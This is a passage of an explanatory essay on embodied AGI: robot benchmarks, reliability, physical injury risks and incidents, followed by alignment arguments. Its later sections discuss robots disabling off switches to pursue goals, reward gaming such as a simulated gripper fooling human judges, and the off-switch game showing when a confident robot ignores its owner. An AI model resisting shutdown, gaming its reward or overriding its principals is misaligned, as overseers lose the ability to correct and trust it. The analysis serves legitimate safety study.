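Some of the failures would look absurd in a person. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. Claude turned the robot back and forth to see a bag better until it lost track of where it was and gave up. On long routes, the models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring the walls. A Gemini model that Google had tuned for robots scored only 27%, though it may have been built on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

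These results are evidence that robots are held back by more than their hands. The models lacked the common sense needed to find someone in an office, even though they could already beat most people at written tests. However, all six models date from 2025. Frontier models have since become much better at exploring the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so Butter-Bench scores could be much higher today. But those games have fixed rules, so doing well at them doesn't establish that a model would notice that a colleague has left the desk.

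Google has been improving its planners in the meantime. Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, can steer another robot dog, Boston Dynamics' Spot, to fetch a snack, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Parada reports that the planner can handle jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes and factories

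In April 2025 the San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence ran one of the best-known tests in unfamiliar homes. It had wheeled robots with two arms tidy kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in the training data. The robots ran π0.5, a VLA trained on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, as well as on data from other robots and the web. Performance in new homes improved as the company added training homes, and with about 100, π0.5 did nearly as well as a model that had trained in the test homes.

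The robots still made plenty of mistakes, and the company had chosen the chores. But the result is good evidence that a robot can do something useful in a kitchen it has never seen. Physical Intelligence's next model, later in 2025, learned partly from its own attempts. The company said a robot using it had made espresso for 13 hours.

DeepMind's results show that robot skills are developing unevenly. Gemini Robotics 2 was its first VLA to control a whole humanoid, including the legs, but Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* describes a video in which robots put a tape into a boombox, screw in a light bulb and tie up a rubbish bag, though such a video can't show how often the robots failed.

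eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reproduces DeepMind's own chart of success rates. A robot with a simple two-fingered gripper succeeded 89.6% of the time at inserting parts precisely, while a robot with a five-fingered hand, which is much harder to control, sealed a ziplock bag only 40% of the time.

Parada says the company's smaller VLA can also adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. If that holds for a wide range of robots, a general model wouldn't have to learn to move from scratch for each new body.

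The successor arrived within four months. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. IT之家 reports that DeepMind tested it on 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, and that it worked 20% to 30% faster than the previous baseline and succeeded 30% to 100% more often, depending on the type of task. If the gains in success rate are relative, a robot that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time.

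Mercedes-Benz then tried the model on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets out of a supply bin and put them into trays in the order in which the cars needed them. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. This is more persuasive than a laboratory demonstration because the robots did useful work in a real factory. But sorting brackets is one repetitive job in a place where the employer controls almost everything, and a home is much less orderly.

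### Dexterity and touch

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data to make robots dexterous. He argues that learning from huge datasets worked best in speech recognition, image labelling and language, and that in each field engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that kept what people need. Speech systems, for example, use methods that telephone engineers developed to compress a voice without losing the words. Nobody has comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back, so learning systems have no suitable starting point.

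Touch also carries a lot of information. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip. Brooks describes an experiment in the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish neuroscientist, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match from the table and took about four times as long.

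Brooks infers from this that video alone won't produce dexterous robots, however much of it companies collect. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money, so he has a commercial interest in this view, though the people he criticises have at least as much money at stake.

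The match experiment also shows the limits of his argument. With very little touch, the woman took much longer but still lit the match. She could see it and feel forces in the rest of her hand. One can reply that she had spent her life learning with working fingertips, whereas a robot trained on video has not.

Teleoperation raises a similar difficulty, because operators can fold laundry with a robot even though they usually feel little or nothing through it. Holson's explanation is that towels and T-shirts are unusually easy to handle. They need only pinching and pulling, the operator can see the grip, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. He lists fifteen harder tasks that an eight-year-old can do. One is to hang up a man's shirt that has a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. Another is for the robot to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

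By December 2025, Physical Intelligence said it had trained robots to do several of Holson's tasks, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. The bow tied by DeepMind's robot is further evidence that vision and practice can achieve more than Brooks expected. But Brooks's prediction was about dexterity in general, and both companies trained their robots for particular tasks. A robot that can tie one kind of ribbon may be no better at other tasks, such as untangling headphones.

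Researchers are also starting to record touch. Brooks describes a device, built by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from a person's own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the person feels some force through the joints. Money and time could therefore reduce the shortage of touch data. The shortage would slow down an AGI too, because however intelligent it was, it couldn't learn how a surface feels without that data.

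### Reliability over many steps

Most household jobs involve a long series of actions, so a robot needs to be far more reliable at each action than at the job as a whole. If the actions are independent and any failure ruins the job, a robot that succeeds at each action with probability p completes n actions with probability pⁿ. The arithmetic is the same as in LeCun's argument about tokens.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Errors in 10,000 movements |
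|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% | Under 0.1% | 400 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 1 |

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail at nearly two in five jobs of 50 steps. At the 10,000 movements a day that Rachman and colleagues imagine, it would make an error about every five minutes during an eight-hour shift.

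As with language models, the formula is too pessimistic if the robot can correct itself. If a robot gets 99% of steps right and corrects 90% of its errors, 0.1% of steps fail permanently, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. Improving this ability may therefore be easier than making every grasp nearly perfect, and general intelligence should help with recovery. A robot can pick up a dropped towel and try again, but some errors can't be undone, such as breaking a glass or injuring someone.

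A robot has to detect an error before it can correct it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports a test in which the planner had to identify from a video which fifth of a task a robot had reached. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The score doesn't directly measure how often the planner would miss a failure, since mistaking a task that is 55% complete for one that is 65% complete may do no harm. But it suggests that keeping track of physical work is still difficult.

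If the 96% success rate in the Mercedes trial applied to single parts, a robot that sorted 1,000 parts a day would leave 40 for somebody to fix. Reducing that to fewer than one would require two more of Karpathy's "nines". Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News. Parada added that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones. An embodied AGI would need both, so the best score on a single factory task overstates how close embodied AGI is.

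### Shipments and forecasts

Humanoid robots are spreading quickly from a very small base. Shipments are projected to reach 82,000 in 2026, about 33 times the number two years earlier. Stanford University puts average selling prices at up to $200,000 in 2024 and considers some humanoids ready for simple assembly and inspection. Work among the public, such as care for the elderly, would need more dexterity and better safety.

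Sales can grow before the robots are much use. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that State of AI had predicted investment would tail off because it expected investors to wait for evidence that customers wanted the machines. Instead, funding roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, because investors were betting that AI would eventually make humanoids useful. Early buyers may be making the same bet.

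Shipments could still help solve the data problem. If a tenth of this year's projected humanoids recorded eight hours of work a day, they would collect about 65,000 hours daily, nearly twelve times the estimated length of the million-episode datasets. Much of it would be repetitive, and a robot learns little about doing laundry from a million recordings of handling the same bracket, so the variety of work would matter more than the number of hours.

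Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, as saying that three years ago he thought robots would probably not be part of daily life in his lifetime. A year later he would have said "maybe 10 years", and he now says between five and ten. He sees unreleased work and has good reasons to be enthusiastic about it, so his estimate is informed but not independent.

Tan's range runs from about 2031 to 2036. If Amodei and Kokotajlo are right, AGI would arrive several years before household robots were common. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 2050 as their median year for AGI, which would put robots in daily life well before it. Robots would not need general intelligence to be useful, so an embodied AGI could come later than both AGI and common household robots.

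### What would settle the question

A comparison with human operators would show whether general intelligence is what robots lack. Researchers could have a new frontier model with no special training in robotics control an unfamiliar robot with arms, and have people operate the same robot through the same controls. If the model matched them at jobs neither had practised, AGI in software would bring most of the available physical competence with it. If newer models kept getting better at mathematics but stayed near 40% on tests like Butter-Bench, physical competence would need its own breakthroughs. Rerunning Butter-Bench would be an easy way to start, since the robot is small and the tasks take minutes.

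Holson's tasks could test a robot's body separately from its AI. If skilled operators couldn't button a shirt by remotely controlling a robot that has no sense of touch, better AI probably couldn't do it with that robot either, and Brooks would be largely right about current humanoids. If the operators could, the shortage of touch data would look much less serious.

The most convincing evidence would come from ordinary use. State of AI calls for data on contract renewals, the hours robots work, how often people have to step in and maintenance costs. For an embodied AGI, a comparable test would be a trial of several months in dozens of homes the developer had never seen, with residents choosing the chores and an outside group counting every human intervention, including remote ones. If the robot needed help only once a month, that would be strong evidence of general physical competence, but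 if it needed help several times a day, it would be closer to a remote-controlled appliance, even if it could do delicate tasks such as tying a bow.

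## The case that a robot's danger is physical, whatever its intelligence

A robot that cannot tidy an unfamiliar kitchen can still injure someone. Many robot-safety engineers therefore start with how heavy and fast the machine is, how hard it can push and what it is carrying. A steel arm that hits a worker's head at a given speed causes the same injury whether a fixed program or an AGI is controlling it. On this view, engineers should limit how much harm the machine could do, because nobody can be sure that its software will always work as intended.

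Tests of robots that share a workspace with people follow the same logic. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, asks engineers to measure how hard the robot could hit or squeeze someone. They may rely on a limit to its force or speed only if it is a designated safety function. They must switch off any other limit for the test, or assume the worst the robot could do. They therefore could not count gentle behavior that depended only on the robot's AI being careful.

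A robot's safety functions must keep working after a single fault, and their chance of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour, or less than one failure in 114 years of continuous running. A robot that gets 99% of its movements right falls far short of that. Most of its mistakes would be harmless, but the gap shows why engineers are reluctant to rely on a neural network alone to protect people.

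### Impact, crushing and sharp tools

When a robot arm bumps into someone in open space, the person recoils and the contact is brief. Someone with a wall or table behind them can't recoil, and the arm can keep pressing, so even a slow robot can crush them. DGUV wants designers to prevent clamping where they can and otherwise confine it to the person's arms and hands. A trapped person must also have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes in the robot's joints. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, notes that the specification for these robots rules out clamping at high speed.

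The shape of the tool matters as well as the force behind it. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag, is fairly easy to bear when a padded surface spreads it over a palm-sized area. The same push through the tip of a screwdriver can break the skin. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center tested robots with sharp tools on lamb tissue and artificial skin. With collision detection turned off, the tools went deep into soft tissue.

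Other injuries involve hardly any force. If a robot drops a pan of boiling water, the scald is much worse than the blow from the pan, and a limit on how hard the arm may push does not prevent it. Heavy objects are a hazard even when the robot keeps hold of them, because they are hard to stop. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for robots that work without a fence.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

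The usual limits on contact between robots and people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that covers 29 places on the body. According to the gripper manufacturer Robotiq, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since incorporated it into ISO 10218-2:2025, its main standard for industrial robot systems. The limits did not change, according to *Cobot Safety*, a guide from another supplier, InMotion.

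DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that researchers based such limits on the point where pressure becomes painful or where minor injury begins, such as swelling or a small bruise. A robot can therefore exceed a limit without causing serious harm.

A rough calculation shows how easily an arm can exceed them. Suppose that the body acts like a spring of stiffness k, and that part of an arm with mass m hits it at speed v. The arm's energy of motion, ½mv², goes into compressing the tissue until the arm stops, at which point the force peaks at

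F = v√(mk)

The table applies this to an arm with 4 kg of moving mass at 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking. The stiffness values come from DGUV and the limits from ISO/TS 15066.

| Part of the body | Stiffness | Peak force at 1 m/s | Limit for steady squeezing | Limit for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 10 N/mm | 200 N | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 25 N/mm | 316 N | 140 N | 280 N |
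| Hand, against a table | 75 N/mm | 548 N | 140 N | 280 N |
| Skull and forehead | 150 N/mm | 775 N | 130 N | None given |

The arm's force would be just within the limit for the abdomen, but above the limit for the chest and nearly twice the limit for a trapped hand. To protect the hand, the arm would have to slow to about half a metre per second. The calculation overstates the force on someone who is free to move, because it treats the body as fixed.

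The force is highest at the skull, which barely deforms. DGUV says that designers should generally rule out contact with the head, even when people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways. A designer can do this for an arm bolted to a bench by keeping its movements low. It is much harder for a humanoid in a home, where a small child's head may be level with the robot's hands. The limits were also meant for adults at work, and DGUV's guidance expressly excludes household robots.

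### The energy of a fall

A humanoid's weight is a hazard even when its arms are still. The energy that a standing robot can release by falling is its mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass:

E = mgh

A 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has about 620 joules of potential energy, as much as a 7 kg bowling ball held nine metres up. If the robot topples stiffly, like a plank 1.8 metres long, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (26 km/h).

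Only part of this energy would go into a person underneath, since the floor and the robot's own parts would absorb some of it. A robot can also soften its fall by bending its knees and putting out its hands. The energy rises steeply with size. Doubling every dimension multiplies the mass by eight and the height by two, so the energy increases sixteenfold, to about 9,900 joules. Halving every dimension instead reduces it to 39 joules. A small robot is therefore much safer to stand next to, but one that is 90 centimetres tall would struggle to cook at an ordinary kitchen counter.

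Humanoid robots still fall often enough to disrupt product launches. In October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree's new H2-X humanoid stumbled after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) doesn't say whether the routine was scripted or remotely controlled. The day before the demonstration, Unitree had released a video in which the same model kicked in a car door and lifted the front of a vehicle.

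### Why switching a humanoid off can be dangerous

Most industrial robots can be made safe by cutting their power. When somebody presses the emergency stop, the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If they lose power, it falls, possibly onto someone nearby.

Brakes that lock a robot's joints keep it from collapsing, but it still topples over in one piece. A stiff 1.8-metre robot leaning by only two degrees when it loses power would hit the floor in less than two seconds, which gives an adult some time to step back but may not be enough for a toddler or someone in a wheelchair.

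It would be better for the robot to crouch or sit down before cutting its own power. But it can do this only if its sensors, computer and motors still work, and people tend to press an emergency stop when one of them has failed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control systems that cope with hardware failures and falls among recent research trends. It also found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

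An incident at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 is harder to excuse. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a humanoid that reportedly lost its remote-control connection, fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers struggled to turn it off. They had to hold it down, according to *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026) in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng. Once the robot was on the floor, cutting the power could no longer make it fall, so a stop button within easy reach would have been safe to use.

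The robot was under remote control before the failure. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the thrashing to a technical fault, not to the robot acting independently. The exact cause remains uncertain because all three reports rely on a video that spread online, and none names the manufacturer or gives its explanation.

### Deaths and injuries at work

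The best evidence for the physical view is that robots with almost no intelligence have been killing people for decades. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed in place. In 32 cases the robot made direct contact with the victim while moving under its own power, which doesn't mean it was making decisions. Most of the robots appear to have been traditional industrial ones, which repeat a programmed path.

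At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In an earlier case, in 1984, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting off its power, and the arm struck him. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, which seems to describe the same death, says he had 15 years of experience in die-casting and the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. In the first US case, at a car plant in 1979, a robot's arm struck a worker, and the robot kept working for half an hour before anyone found the body.

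Forty-one deaths in 26 years is fewer than two a year, though Layne's keyword search could have missed records that didn't mention a robot. Deaths stayed roughly constant from one five-year period to the next, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. US installations may have grown more slowly, but the average robot seems to have become less deadly.

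Injuries are far more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured their operators, 355 of them in manufacturing.

Layne recommends keeping people out of the robot's enclosure and shutting off all power before anyone enters for maintenance. Neither precaution needs AI, which supports the engineers' preference for physical barriers. But a household humanoid has to work where people live, so a fence would defeat its purpose.

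### The kick in Xinjiang

Humanoids have already hurt people at public shows. A video that spread in June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 kicking a young boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-west China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) cites a Shanghai Daily report that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother thought staff reacted slowly.

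Accounts of who controlled the robot differ. The parents said that staff were operating it and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. In *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, Lim (2026) cites a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. Lim describes such shows as displays of programmed moves.

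Both accounts could be true, since an operator may have started a scripted routine. A script would also explain why the 32 kg robot stumbled, recovered its balance and carried on with its act, as Newsbomb's *Κίνα* describes. Neither account suggests that the robot chose to kick him.

Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 N. That is less than half of ISO/TS 15066's limit for a brief impact to an adult's abdomen, which seems low for a kick that made a child double over. The figure may describe a steady push, because the peak force of a kick is probably much higher. By the formula above, 3 kg of leg moving at 4 metres per second would produce almost 700 N.

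It wasn't the G1's only accident. Lim reports that one injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi in March. NDTV describes a robot that tripped during a school sports day in Xinjiang in May and then threw kung-fu kicks near the other performers. The dance and the kung fu were presumably scripted too, but neither report establishes how the robots were controlled.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

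Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Few outsiders have seen the company's robots up close.

Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) describes the complaint. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 humanoid produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee. Kalil doesn't say whether that robot was acting autonomously, following a script or under remote control. Gruendel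 also alleges that Figure abandoned the certification of an emergency stop.

The claim about force is physically plausible. Twenty times the steady limit for the skull is 2,600 N, which a 4 kg arm moving at about 3.4 metres per second would reach in the simple model above. This doesn't show that the test went as Gruendel describes, and a machine doesn't use its maximum force in normal work.

Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. According to the complaint, however, he had received a raise and a favourable review weeks before he was fired, and the company told him it was firing him because of a change in business direction. If that is accurate, Figure has given two different reasons for firing him. No ruling or settlement appears to be public,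 so the claims remain untested.

### What more intelligence would prevent

Better perception might well have prevented the kick in Xinjiang. A robot that noticed the boy leaning in could have stopped its routine, but a fairly simple sensor could also have stopped it whenever anyone came within reach. Many of the maintenance deaths were preventable in the same way. A smarter industrial robot could stay off while someone was inside its enclosure, or clear its own jams so nobody had to go in.

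Preventing some injuries requires much finer perception. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator, highlights the need for collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities, and for measures to reduce finger amputations after contact. A system that recognises a person but loses track of a hand behind a workpiece could still cut off a finger. Better AI should help a lot with this problem.

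Anticipation could help even more, because it gives the robot more time to react. If a robot needs 0.3 seconds to notice a child and another 0.2 seconds to stop its arm, a child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres before the arm stops. If the robot saw a ball roll past and expected a child to follow, it could slow down before the child appeared. Nobody can write down every such cue in advance, so general intelligence would be an advantage.

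People are a counterexample to the strictest version of the physical view. A 70 kg adult falls with about as much energy as a 70 kg humanoid, and can easily punch harder than ISO/TS 15066 allows. Yet adults cook and dance around one another every day with few serious injuries, largely because they see each other coming and catch themselves when they trip. The comparison isn't exact, because people are softer than metal and their legs don't lose power. But it shows that weight and strength mainly determine how bad an accident could be, while perception and judgement strongly affect how often accidents happen.

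Intelligence can't stop a motor from breaking or a battery from failing, but an intelligent robot could reduce the harm by keeping away from a sleeping baby, carrying hot pans low and requesting repairs when a joint starts to slip. A robot that depends on a model in the cloud might be unable to take these precautions if it lost its connection, and would then need a simpler onboard system to stop it safely.

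More hours near people may also outweigh greater safety per hour. Layne expects workers' exposure to increase as robots become cheaper, more mobile and more collaborative. If intelligence made robots ten times less likely to injure someone in each hour near people, but owners therefore let robots spend a hundred times as many hours there, injuries would rise tenfold.

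## The case that general intelligence makes a robot more dangerous

Better perception and judgement would prevent many accidents, but only in a robot whose goals match what people want. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro have all argued that intelligence makes matters worse when a machine's goal is slightly wrong. One of Russell's lecture slides reads "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" A capable robot is more likely than a clumsy one to achieve a bad goal.

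In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses this claim, the orthogonality thesis, to reject the common reply that a truly intelligent machine would realise its goal was foolish and drop it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach an end, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing a disease. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not which are likely, and Bostrom allows that competent designers might give a machine exactly the goal they intended. The dispute is therefore largely about how often designers would get the goal wrong, and how much harm a small mistake could do.

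### Misspecified goals

A goal is misspecified when the score or instruction that designers give a machine differs from what they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more.

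Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. A vase stands in the shortest path, and going round it takes an extra five seconds, so the robot scores half a point more by knocking it over. The broken vase is a side effect, which happens because the designers left vases out of the score. They could deduct 20 points for breaking one, but the room also contains sockets, walls and other people's belongings, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption.

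A more general fix would be to penalise the robot for any change to the room. If the penalty compares the room with how it looked at the start, though, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving things. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a machine with a body. A robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box may drop it on someone, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone.

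The robot could also game its reward, earning a high score without doing the job. If the score depends on seeing no mess, the robot can cover the mess or turn off its cameras. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. Designers might reward it for using bleach because cleaning an office takes a lot of bleach, and it could then pour the bleach down the drain. The problem gets worse as robots become more capable, because they can find more of these tricks. If a person hands out the reward, the robot has an incentive to coerce that person.

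Simulated robots have gamed their rewards. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained one to grasp an object by having people judge short video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Trial and error favoured whatever the judges approved, so the robot could learn this without any concept of deception.

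Learning by trial and error can be dangerous even when the robot has the right goal. Amodei and colleagues give the examples of a robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and one that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash it with soap. General intelligence should mostly reduce this danger, because a system that already knows about electricity and pets doesn't have to learn about them by experimenting.

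That knowledge also weakens the vase example, because today's language models can explain why people don't want broken vases, and the robots researchers had in mind in 2016 could not. Most vision-language-action models also learn by imitating people, who usually walk round vases, rather than by maximising a score. But a system can have this knowledge and still be trained with rewards for speed, and companies such as Physical Intelligence have begun to let robots learn from their own attempts. The more these companies rely on reinforcement learning to make robots faster than their human teachers, the more the 2016 problems will matter.

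### Instrumental goals

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, useful for almost any final aim.

Suppose the robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it has a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of being switched off first. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of success to 100%. The robot would have no reason not to do this, and even a gain of 0.1 percentage points would be reason enough to do it. The danger again comes from what the designers left out of the goal, although LeCun thinks they would simply build in the missing limits.

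*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) makes a similar argument about a chess-playing robot. Omohundro had chosen chess for an earlier talk, the text of which is *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), because another speaker had just suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines than military robots. Omohundro wanted to show that even a chess machine could be harmful.

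A robot built to win as many chess games as possible has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. Roboticists may therefore be wrong when they reassure nervous onlookers, as they often do, that "We can always unplug it!" In Omohundro's account, the robot would also have reasons to break into computers for more processing power and to resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

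Bostrom calls this last tendency goal-content integrity. He considers it more fundamental for software than survival, because software can switch bodies or copy itself. An embodied AGI that could carry on in another robot would have little reason to fight for a particular body, and pressing the stop button on that body would not stop the AGI.

Intelligence matters to the argument because the robot has to recognize that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal, and Bostrom thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a goal has no meaning outside the search space on which its designers defined it. A chess program searches only through chess moves, so it will never guard its plug however well it plays. The objection is right about chess programs but much weaker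 for a general model controlling a robot, because that model can represent plugs, switches and the people who reach for them.

The strength of the incentive is less clear. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and others. The theorem shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. But companies don't pick reward functions at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards preserving its desires and keeping its choices open. He would not give better than even odds that such an agent would act to promote its own survival. Clark concedes that an incentive of unknown size doesn't allow a prediction.

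The coffee robot's incentive to disable its off switch would probably be weak in practice, because the errand takes a few minutes, people rarely interrupt it, and disabling the switch takes time. An open-ended goal, such as winning as many chess games as possible, creates a much stronger incentive. For robots, the case still rests mainly on theory. Tests of whether AI resists shutdown have mostly used language models without bodies, and the software agents that got around their restrictions in 2026 weren't controlling robots.

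### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to build robots that are uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows when this uncertainty would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In the game, a robot is considering an action and aims to maximise U, the action's value to a person, but it doesn't know what U is. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

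Acting at once is worth the average value, E[U]. A rational person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so it can never be worse than acting or switching off. The incentive to defer is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

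It is above zero whenever the robot gives some chance to the action being good and some chance to its being bad.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 20% chance that the pile contains something important, which is worth −20.

Acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Deferring to a perfect owner: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

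The robot does better by asking. But real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer a share e of the time, whatever is in the pile, the robot loses some good outcomes and lets through some bad ones:

Deferring: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4, the value of acting, when e = 1/3. If the owner is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring the owner.

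The owner's error rate at which the robot stops having an incentive to defer depends on how sure the robot is that the papers are rubbish. If it is certain, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), where e is the chance that the owner makes a mistake. The two are equal if the owner is perfect, but acting is worth more if there is any chance of a mistake. If the robot gives a probability p to the papers being rubbish, where p is at least two-thirds, it has an incentive to defer only when e is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

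| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect owner | Owner's error rate at which the incentive ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The table uses the robot's confidence, which may be misplaced. A robot that was wrongly 99% sure would ignore an owner who made one mistake in thirty, even though the owner was the better judge.

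Deferring isn't always right, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. They also warn that a robot made as uncertain as possible would be useless. Russell (2019) explains how an uncertain robot could still fetch coffee. The request is evidence that coffee is worth more than the robot would otherwise assume, and the robot's uncertainty about everything else doesn't matter so long as it leaves those things alone.

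The game relies on strong assumptions, most importantly that the robot is already trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on building AI that accepts correction, calls achieving this a difficult open problem. If the robot is pursuing another goal, its uncertainty about what people want gives it no reason to obey them.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error could lead a robot to ignore an order to shut down. In its example, there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, and the error matters in half of those cases. When it does, it lowers the result by 50 points. This reduces the average by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2. The robot ignores the shutdown order because it wrongly calculates that carrying on is better. A hard-coded switch that the robot can't overrule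 raises the average to 0.9, but only if the robot can't find a way round it. The problem is serious because people most need a shutdown button when other safeguards have failed.

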